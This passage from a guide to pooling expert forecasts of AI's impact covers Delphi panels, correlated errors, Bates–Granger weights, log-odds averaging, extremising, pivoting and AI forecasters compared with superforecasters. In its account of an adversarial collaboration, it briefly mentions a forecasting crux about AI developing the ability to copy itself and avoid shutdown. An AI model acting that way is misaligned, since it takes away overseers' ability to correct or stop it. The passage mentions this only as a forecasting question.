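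Hemming and colleagues found that the groups' average estimates were almost always better than the individuals', and that the second round improved both, though not every revision was an improvement. These questions were short-term, and most had past measurements to draw on, so the result is only modest evidence about forecasts for 2030. Even with short-term questions, nobody could score the one about stranded turtles, because the data collection method changed during the study.

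Rowe and Wright's review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) also favours Delphi. Delphi did better than simple averages of judgments from people who had never interacted in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, warns that few studies test Delphi's accuracy and that these often don't describe the conditions they tested, so it is hard to tell which part of the method helps.

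There is also evidence against sharing forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing one another's predictions made people's answers more similar and could make the group less accurate. One compromise is to circulate reasons and evidence but not the group's numbers, and have the facilitator ask about odd estimates privately. If the second-round estimates are much closer together and nobody can name a new fact that changed their estimate, people have probably copied one another, and it is better to use the first round.

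Organisers should also not push for a consensus, because the most confident person may win the argument. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average. Hemming and colleagues criticise international bodies that ask expert groups for a consensus without explaining how to reach it. IDEA instead combines the separate estimates arithmetically.

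### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

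The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The groups also agreed about much of the future, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

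The project was more useful for finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups' other top cruxes were mostly different. The worried group's were about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power. Near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's forecasts much.

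Long arguments in other fields also tend to end without one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of academics who had worked with their scientific opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

For a sector forecast, an hour spent looking for cruxes is probably more useful than weeks of trying to persuade people. Suppose an insider gives a 60% chance that half of all wards will use the AI records system by 2030, and a purchasing manager gives 10%. The organiser asks each of them for two more forecasts, one assuming the main hospital insurer accepts AI-written records by the end of 2028 and one assuming it doesn't.

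| | Chance that the insurer accepts | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Forecast today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Purchasing manager | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Each person's forecast today must equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think the insurer is to accept. For the manager, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the numbers don't match, the organiser should ask again. The two people's forecasts are 50 points apart now, and will be 40 points apart if the insurer accepts and 25 if it refuses, so the insurer's decision is a good crux. The remaining disagreement is about nurses and budgets.

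Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues is often sensible, but then if one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too.

### Who ends up in the sample

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves any error that most of the group shares. Selection is one source of shared error. Most people who apply to AI labs already expect AI to matter. Nurses who couldn't stand the records system may have left nursing, leaving those who have learned to live with it. Selection also happens when only some of the people invited reply. About 3% of the experts invited by Karger and colleagues finished their survey. In the reef study, 76 of the 305 people invited completed the first round and 58 completed the second.

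Referrals narrow the sample further. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. When Hemming and colleagues asked participants to nominate experts, the participants named 85 men and 37 women. In a second question, which is easy to add, they asked for people who weren't considered experts but might have some insight, and participants named 37 men and 31 women.

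An organiser can check whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't by phoning 20 randomly chosen non-repliers and asking them one question from the survey. It is even easier to compare the first-round answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. If the answers differ, the defensible correction is to reweight the sample using a characteristic known for everyone. Suppose 40 respondents from teaching hospitals give an average forecast of 50% and 20 from other hospitals give 20%. The plain average is 40%. If only a tenth of the country's hospitals are teaching hospitals, the reweighted average is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20%, or 23%.

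Reweighting by hospital type can't correct the bias if enthusiasts were more likely to reply from both kinds of hospital. Subtracting another ten points for enthusiasm would be a guess, and widening the range would show the uncertainty more honestly.

### Forecasters with something to gain

An AI researcher may own shares in the company whose products she is forecasting, and her lab may need investors to expect rapid progress. A doctor may earn a fee for each scan he reads, and a professional body may want to protect its members' jobs and status. Academics need grants, and a bold forecast in either direction attracts publicity.

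Anonymous answers only partly address conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues note that some of their panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, and argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity protects panellists who disagree with their employers, but if half a panel owns shares in AI companies, any effect on their judgment will still be in the average.

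The best way to check whether interests are shaping forecasts is to ask everyone to declare theirs, then compare people who do similar work but have different stakes, such as salaried doctors and doctors paid per scan, or lab researchers and academics who study the same models. Another check is to compare what someone says in public with a private forecast they are paid more for if it is accurate. If the two differ, the private forecast is the better one to use.

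A forecaster's stake in the outcome is not a good enough reason to discount the forecast. Adjusting insiders' recent near-term forecasts of AI capability for hype would have made them less accurate. The stake may also result from the belief, because someone who expects AI to succeed is more likely to take a job that pays in shares. And people with a stake often have the best evidence, as a purchasing manager does about the project she is defending.

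Correcting a group's forecasts for self-interest is defensible when its resolved forecasts on similar questions have been biased towards its interests, and the correction should be no larger than that bias. Without such a record, it is better to check the forecasters' reasons and recruit people with opposing interests. The standard should be stricter for whoever runs the exercise. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

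### Evidence counted twice

Insiders read the same benchmark results and essays and often talk to the same few hundred people, and practitioners go to the same conferences. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model experts as people who combine pieces of information into an estimate. Two experts' estimates become more alike when the pieces of information are correlated and when the experts weight them similarly. They become less alike when the experts make more random mistakes, so disagreement isn't always a sign of independent thinking.

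Forecasters who share information can still disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that a group should combine its members' evidence before it combines their probabilities, and count any shared evidence only once. Suppose two insiders each know of ten hospital trials of AI records systems, six of which succeeded. Each forecasts a 60% chance of success, so their average is also 60%. But they both know about eight of the same trials, including all six successes, and each knows of two failures that the other doesn't. Together they know of 12 trials with six successes, which suggests a 50% chance.

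Most people's evidence is less tidy than this, but an organiser can still ask each person for the three or four facts that mattered most and see how often the same ones come up. If 30 of 50 insiders cite the same METR chart, their forecasts depend heavily on it. The organiser should then check how good the chart is and give those 30 forecasts the combined weight of a few independent ones.

### How many forecasts there really are

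Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how few. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance, v, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of v ÷ m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

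m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 50 insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, this is 50 ÷ 20.6, or about 2.4. For 100 insiders it is about 2.46, and it can't exceed 2.5 however many are added, because the formula approaches 1 ÷ r as n grows.

| Correlation of errors | 5 people | 10 people | 50 people | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
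| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than 50 whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call it surprising how little another correlated expert usually adds.

Ignoring the correlation makes a forecast look far more certain than it is. If each of the 50 insiders is typically wrong by 10 points, their average would typically be wrong by about 1.4 points if their errors were independent, but by about 6.4 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) found that, for 85 people's answers to 180 questions, methods that assumed independence were overconfident and a method that allowed for correlation scored better.

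Now suppose five practitioners join who are as accurate as the insiders. Their errors also have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, but only 0.1 with the insiders' errors. Averaging the two groups' averages is then as good as averaging 3.5 independent forecasters, and the gain is about 30 times what 50 more insiders would add. Most of this gain depends on giving the two groups equal weight. If all 55 people count equally, the average is only as good as that of 2.8 independent forecasters.

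The practitioners also have to be reasonably accurate. If their errors are typically 1.4 times as large as the insiders', weighting the two groups equally gives an effective number of 2.3, slightly worse than the insiders alone. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the general rule that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate kind of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the kind whose members have the least error in common.

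### Estimating the correlation

With enough resolved questions, r is easy to estimate. Find the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the average squared error of the group's mean forecast. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio, R, and

r = (nR − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose that over six resolved questions, 20 insiders have an average squared error of 100, and their mean forecast has an average squared error of 25. R is then 0.25, so r is about 0.21 and the effective number is 4. Questions about quantities, such as the share of wards using a tool, work best because on yes-or-no questions chance in the outcome affects everyone's error, which makes r look higher.

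Six questions provide very little data for estimating correlations between forecasters, especially if the questions all depend on how fast one kind of model improved. With 50 people, a separate correlation for each pair would require 1,225 estimates. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* instead recommends using the same correlation for every pair, and reports that this beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short records.

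When nothing has resolved yet, the correlation between the forecasts themselves is an unreliable guide to whether their errors are correlated, because forecasts can also move together when everyone is right. Broomell and Budescu cite an average correlation of 0.60 between the forecasts of managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who were predicting advertising pages, and 0.76 to 0.97 in studies of medicine, economics and sport. If all the managers expect more advertising in a year when more really appears, their forecasts will be correlated even if their errors aren't.

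To estimate how correlated two insiders' errors are, the organiser can ask someone who knows the group, "If one insider turns out to be ten points too high, how much too high do you expect another to be?" An answer of four points means a correlation of 0.4. The evidence that people listed provides a second estimate. If two people each rely on ten equally important facts and share five of them, their errors should have a correlation of about 0.5. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found in experiments that correlations people judged directly varied less than those derived in other ways, and that averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates.

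Averaging 0.4 and 0.5 gives a starting guess of 0.45. If the organiser gives this guess the weight of ten resolved questions, combining it with the 0.21 from the six questions gives (10 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.21) ÷ 16, or 0.36. The 20 insiders then count as about 2.6 people, instead of the 4 implied by 0.21 alone. The weight of ten is a judgment, so it is worth trying five and 20 to see whether the final forecast changes much.

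The same calculation shows how discussion can make individual forecasters more accurate on average but their mean forecast less accurate. Suppose ten people start with an average squared error of 100 and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, so their mean forecast has a squared error of 100 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 28. After discussion, their average squared error falls to 60 but the correlation rises to 0.5, so the squared error of the mean rises to 60 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 33. An organiser can detect this only by keeping the first-round forecasts and scoring them alongside the second-round ones.

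## Weighting and pooling the forecasts

Once the organiser has two rounds of forecasts and a rough idea of how correlated their errors are, they need a rule for combining the forecasts into one number. Every rule assumes something about the forecasters, such as that they are equally accurate or that they know different things. Rules with stronger assumptions can do better when those assumptions hold, but they usually need more past results than anyone has for impact forecasts.

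### The mean and the median

The simplest way to pool forecasts is to take their mean. No other weighting is more accurate if all forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair are equally correlated. Real panels never meet these conditions exactly, but the mean still does well. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy and that simple methods often perform well compared with complex ones. In one of the studies, most of the gain came from averaging the first two or three forecasts.

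Three decades later, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in *Forecast combinations* (2022). In a competition with 100,000 data series, a plain average of several methods came third on the yearly series. Researchers call the success of plain averages the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on past accuracy ought to do better. Most of the evidence comes from statistical models that predict economic data, which have long records. Insiders and practitioners have much shorter records, which makes their weights harder to estimate, but the two groups may also differ more than the models do.

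The median is the main alternative to the mean. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock show and found that the median guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight. Wang and colleagues report no agreement on whether the mean or the median is generally better.

The choice between the mean and the median matters most when a few answers are extreme. Suppose five people forecast annual growth of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 30%. The mean is 8% and the median is 3%. If the last person misplaced a decimal point, 3% is clearly better. If she has thought hard about AI-run companies and the others haven't, the median discards the most important answer on the panel, as it did with the few people who expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem soon. Asking her how she reached 30% will settle this better than a formula.

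Both rules fail when one group outnumbers the other, so it is better to pool within each group and then combine the two results. Poor forecasters can also make the average less accurate. Wang and colleagues describe a method that first drops any forecaster who does worse than a naive benchmark, then removes pairs whose errors are highly correlated. For an impact forecast, the benchmark could be the base rate.

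### The best weights for two correlated sources

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose neither group is biased, the insiders' pooled forecast has a typical error of a, the practitioners' has a typical error of b, and the two errors have a correlation of r. If the insiders get a weight of w and the practitioners 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

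w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At the bottom its slope is zero:

2wa² − 2(1 − w)b² + 2(1 − 2w)rab = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight for the insiders:

w = (b² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab)

Suppose both groups forecast the share of wards that will use an AI records system, and the insiders are typically wrong by 3 percentage points and the practitioners by 2. The table shows the best weight and compares its typical error with those of two simpler rules. The practitioners' forecast alone always has a typical error of 2.00.

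| Correlation of errors | Best insider weight | Error with best weight | Error with insider weight fixed at 0.31 | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 2.18 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.29 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 1.95 | 2.19 | 2.38 |

If the two groups' errors are independent, the insiders should still get almost a third of the weight despite being less accurate, because their errors partly cancel the practitioners'. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the insiders should get only a seventh, and including them barely improves accuracy. Equal weights beat the practitioners alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

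The formula leaves out bias, such as a tendency in both groups to guess too high. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) accounts for bias by replacing variances and covariances with average squared errors and average products of errors, which include it. Errors can also persist from one period to the next. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correcting a combined forecast for this can help more than combining did. If last quarter's pooled forecast was 10 points too low and about half of an error usually carries over, the correction adds 5 points to this quarter's forecast. This works for a quantity forecast every quarter, but not for a single question about 2030.

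### What a negative weight means

At a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for the insiders is −0.24. If the insiders forecast 24% of wards and the practitioners 20%, the combined forecast is 1.24 × 20 − 0.24 × 24, or about 19%, which is lower than either group's forecast.

A negative weight on the insiders makes sense if the two groups usually err in the same direction and the insiders err by more. An insider forecast above the practitioners' then suggests that both are too high. Suppose the errors were perfectly correlated and the insiders' errors were always 1.5 times as large. Whenever the insiders were 6 points too high, the practitioners would be 4 points too high, and weights of −2 on the insiders and 3 on the practitioners would cancel the error exactly.

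Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that the weight on the less accurate forecast turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 2/3, and that the best weight is very sensitive to the correlation in that region. Suppose the organiser estimates the correlation of 0.8 from six resolved questions. The true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.93 (one standard error either way), which would put the best insider weight between about 0.16 and −0.9.

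The possible gain is also much smaller than the possible loss. The negative weight cuts the typical error from 2.00 to 1.95 if the true correlation is 0.8, but raises it to 2.20 if the true correlation is 0.5.

The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this amounts to lowering the estimated overlap between forecasts, which makes sense when the estimate is unreliable. Zero isn't always the best limit, however. Radchenko and colleagues used data from the European Central Bank's long-running survey of professional forecasters to choose the limit, and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. No panel on AI's impact has such a long record, so an organiser who finds a negative weight should use zero and ask why the two groups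 are making the same mistakes.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

The Bates and Granger formula treats the errors and the correlation as known. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain that estimating them makes the weight itself uncertain, and this adds to the error of the combined forecast. In the simplest case, the addition to the squared error is

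variance of the estimated weight × average squared gap between the two forecasts

Take the insiders and practitioners again, with a correlation of 0.5. The squared error with the best weight is 3.86 (1.96²), and the average squared gap is 9 + 4 − 6 = 7. If the errors are normally distributed and the organiser estimates the weight from n resolved questions, the expected squared error works out at

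3.86 × (1 + 1 ÷ (n − 2))

With six questions, the estimated weight gives 4.82, slightly worse than the 4.75 from equal weights. It needs 30 questions to beat the practitioners' forecast alone, and few impact panels will resolve that many comparable questions within a decade.

Even the right weights often improve accuracy only slightly. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprisingly large amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful. In the first row of the table, moving the insider weight from 0.31 to 0.5 raises the typical error by only 8%.

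A common compromise is to estimate each group's accuracy but ignore the correlation. Each group's weight is then proportional to one divided by its average squared error, which gives the insiders a weight of (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 1/4), or 0.31. Clemen reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly when Newbold and Granger compared methods in 1974, and a later study by Winkler and Makridakis agreed. Claeskens and colleagues quote Smith and Wallis (2009), who also advise ignoring the correlation, but who found that a simple average should still beat estimated weights, with or without the correlation, when the best weights are close to equal.

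A more cautious version uses the typical error instead of its square, which gives the insiders a weight of 0.40. A handful of resolved questions could not justify weights much further from equal. The correlation is still worth estimating because it determines how wide the range around the pooled forecast should be.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

For a yes-or-no event, the organiser also has to choose what to average. The insider gave a 60% chance that half of all wards will use the system by 2030, and the purchasing manager gave 10%, so the mean of their probabilities is 35%.

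The alternative is to average log odds. The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 10% is odds of 0.11. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here the pooled odds are the square root of 1.5 × 0.11, or 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

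Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds differ most when someone is nearly certain. If one person says 99% and another says 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 91%. Averaging log odds is reasonable when near-certainty reflects strong evidence, as with an insurer's lawyer who has read the draft rule, but not when it comes from a vendor's salesman. With log odds, a single answer of 0% also makes the pooled forecast 0% whatever the others say, so the organiser has to limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%.

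Averaging probabilities is safer when the forecasters have different theories and only one can be right. Suppose the insider thinks agents will install themselves and the manager thinks every hospital will need a tender. Giving each theory an even chance produces a forecast of 35% without treating their disagreement as evidence. However, Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that the mean of several well-calibrated but different forecasts is too cautious.

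### When to push the average away from 50%

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two causes of this caution in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, probabilities can't go above 100%, so when a person's best judgment would be 95%, random errors can move their forecast much further down than up, which pulls the mean towards the middle. This affects the median much less. Second, each person knows only part of the evidence and stays closer to 50% to allow for what they don't know, although the group as a whole may know it. This affects the mean, the median and the log-odds average alike.

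The correction, called extremising, multiplies the pooled log odds by a number d greater than 1:

new odds = (pooled odds)^d

Raising the pooled odds to the power d = 2 turns a forecast of 70% into 84%, and 30% into 16%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) estimated d from past questions. The method beat several widely used pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

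The right value of d depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose a hospital is initially equally likely to keep or drop the system, and five people then each learn one fact that raises their probability of its being kept to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the five facts are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%, so d should be 5. If all five people learned the same fact, the combined probability is still 70% and d should be 1.

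In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that extremising helped ordinary teams a great deal but did little for teams of superforecasters, who already shared what they knew. A panel that has spent a week exchanging reasons resembles the superforecasters, so extremising makes more sense with the first-round answers. There is also little reason to extremise the forecasts of insiders who have all seen the same benchmark results.

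For technology adoption, 50% is often the wrong starting point. If 10% of comparable tools reach half of all wards in three years, and five people with independent evidence each forecast 20%, each person's evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Together, their evidence raises the odds by a factor of 2.25⁵, which gives a probability of about 86%. Pushing their 20% away from 50% with d = 5 would instead give 0.1%. The forecast should therefore be pushed away from the base rate, and only as far as the evidence is independent.

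No formula based only on the probabilities can detect overlapping evidence. In the earlier example from Babic and colleagues, two insiders both said 60% because they knew about the same successful trials, but the combined evidence pointed to 50%. Extremising would have moved the forecast further from 50%.

### Asking people what others will say

One extra question can reveal some of the overlap in forecasters' information. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's.

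Suppose ten ward managers estimate what share of wards will use the AI system in 2029. All of them have read a vendor's survey that suggests 30%. Their experience at their own hospitals, taken together, suggests 10%. If each gives the survey and their own experience equal weight, their average estimate is 20%. Taking a plain average counts the survey ten times, as if it were ten separate pieces of evidence.

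When a manager guesses what the others will say, she knows they have read the survey too. She doesn't know their experience, so her best guess is that it points to her own estimate. On average, these guesses come to halfway between 30% and 20%, or 25%. The managers' estimates are lower than their guesses about one another, so their private evidence must be pulling them down. Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, moves the forecast further in that direction. The simplest version is

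pivoted forecast = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others)

This gives 20 + (20 − 25) = 15%. To move all the way to the private evidence in this example, the organiser divides the gap by the weight people put on their own experience, here a half, which gives 20 − 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10%. The organiser can estimate this weight from how much a person's guess about others rises when their own estimate is one point higher.

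Pivoting beat the simple average in several of Palley and Soll's studies. But with small panels, the gap between the average forecast and the average guess of others' forecasts may be noise. If the ten guesses typically differ by 10 points, their average has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 5 is only weak evidence. The method also assumes that people can guess what others think. Insiders probably can for other insiders but may not be able to for ward managers, so it is best to pivot within each group.

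*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies the same idea to questions with a few possible answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts the share of others who will give it, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, "yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the method selects the correct answer, "no".

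Across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. But those questions already had answers, and some people in the crowd knew them, whereas nobody knows how many wards will use a system in 2029. The method could still help if a minority has real private evidence. For example, 60% of purchasing managers might say hospitals will buy the system when everyone expected 75% to say so, because the dissenters know that next year's budgets are frozen. A minority with an eccentric theory could also be larger than expected, so the organiser should read the dissenters' reasons before following them.

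### Weights from test questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts before their forecasts resolve, using their answers to about ten test questions from the same field. The organiser already has the answers to these questions or will have them soon. For a panel on hospitals, the questions could include the median time from tender to installation last year. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question.

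For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of true answers fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄, the model calculates

L = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)]

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an L at least this large. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could always be right by giving a range of 0% to 100%. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

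The table shows three experts who answered ten questions with equally narrow ranges, and a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 89% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 11% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0% |

Small differences in the answers lead to large differences in weight. If both of expert A's misses had been below the range, the score would have been 0.30, although a perfectly calibrated person could easily miss that way by chance. The weights can also concentrate on one or two people, which loses the benefit of averaging different errors.

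The main dispute is whether Cooke's weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008, Robert Clemen left out test questions one at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and found that they beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could be chance. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the test questions and tested them on the rest. The weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

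The evidence for performance weighting is good, though Cooke was testing his own method. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts had narrower ranges and so carried about twice as much information as equal weights, but they scored only about three-quarters as well on calibration. Someone who mainly needs well-calibrated ranges could reasonably keep equal weights. A ministry planning for 2030 also has to ask whether skill at estimating last year's tender times carries over to forecasts about a tool that no hospital has bought yet. Even so, the test is easy to run, and anyone whose ranges miss six answers out of ten is probably giving ranges that are too narrow on the real question as well.

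### Weighting by step or by person

All of these rules can give each person one weight for the whole forecast or a separate weight for each step. The two groups' records favour separate weights, since insiders have been fairly accurate about near-term capability and much less accurate about driverless taxis. Kahneman and Klein's finding that people are often expert in one part of their job but not in another also supports separate weights.

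Suppose the forecast has only two steps. The insider gives a 90% chance that the system will work and a 60% chance that hospitals will adopt it if it does. The practitioner gives 50% and 20%.

| Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights by person | Average of 0.9 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.2 | 32% |
| Equal weights by step | 0.70 × 0.40 | 28% |
| 80% weight to the better-placed person at each step | 0.82 × 0.28 | 23% |

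The first two methods use the same weights but give different answers because multiplying the averages ignores the correlation between the forecasts for the two steps. Here, the insider's forecasts are higher for both steps.

The main objection to weighting forecasters separately for each step is that a person's errors are often correlated across steps. Someone who expects too much of AI models will probably also expect them to overcome hospital rules. A practitioner who has used only poor tools may underestimate both how well the next one will work and how many nurses would want it. A question that begins "if the system works" doesn't fully prevent this, because the practitioner still has to imagine a system she has never seen.

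Ignoring these shared errors makes the final range too narrow. Suppose each of five steps is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, so a 15% forecast has a range of roughly 10% to 23%. If the errors at each pair of steps have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 2, and the range is roughly 7% to 30%.

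Weighting by step also requires five weights instead of one, and even one is hard to estimate. A reasonable compromise is to set rough weights before seeing any answers, such as two-thirds for the group with the better evidence at each step and one-third for the other. This also stops the organiser from choosing weights that produce a convenient answer. The organiser can then check whether people whose estimates are high for their group on one step tend to have high estimates on the others. If they do, the range should be wider, and the forecast weighted by person is useful for comparison.

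### Generalists and AI forecasters as a third source

Generalist forecasters are a third source, and AI systems can now do much of their work far more cheaply. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity with superforecasters for a system from Cassi AI and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one measured would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the other submissions the figure was about 15%, so they may still be slightly worse.

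Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are fair. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

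Good Judgment's most relevant objection for pooling is that AI systems may copy market prices. Half of the benchmark's question types come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the systems may see the current price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 entrants and found that none clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. An AI forecaster that copies a market adds no information to it, and a question about hospital wards may have no market to copy.

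The nursing question looks more like those in the benchmark's other half, which uses data series such as economic statistics. In that half, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. But the nursing question, unlike those questions, resolves too slowly for the leaderboard to score.

Results from Metaculus, which keeps its human forecasts current, support a more cautious conclusion. Its score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. Wilson gives the bot team's average as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals did. At −0.26 the figure is 99.7%, and if the two teams were equally good, a gap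 at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were still human.

In the spring tournament described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter such agents. Together, the results suggest that a good AI forecaster can stand in for an individual superforecaster on ordinary short-term questions.

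A source of forecasts can be useful in a pool even when it is less accurate than another source. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than market prices on a harder set of 1,610 questions. Combining its forecasts with the prices was still more accurate than using the prices alone, as the Bates and Granger formula predicts when the two sources' errors differ enough.

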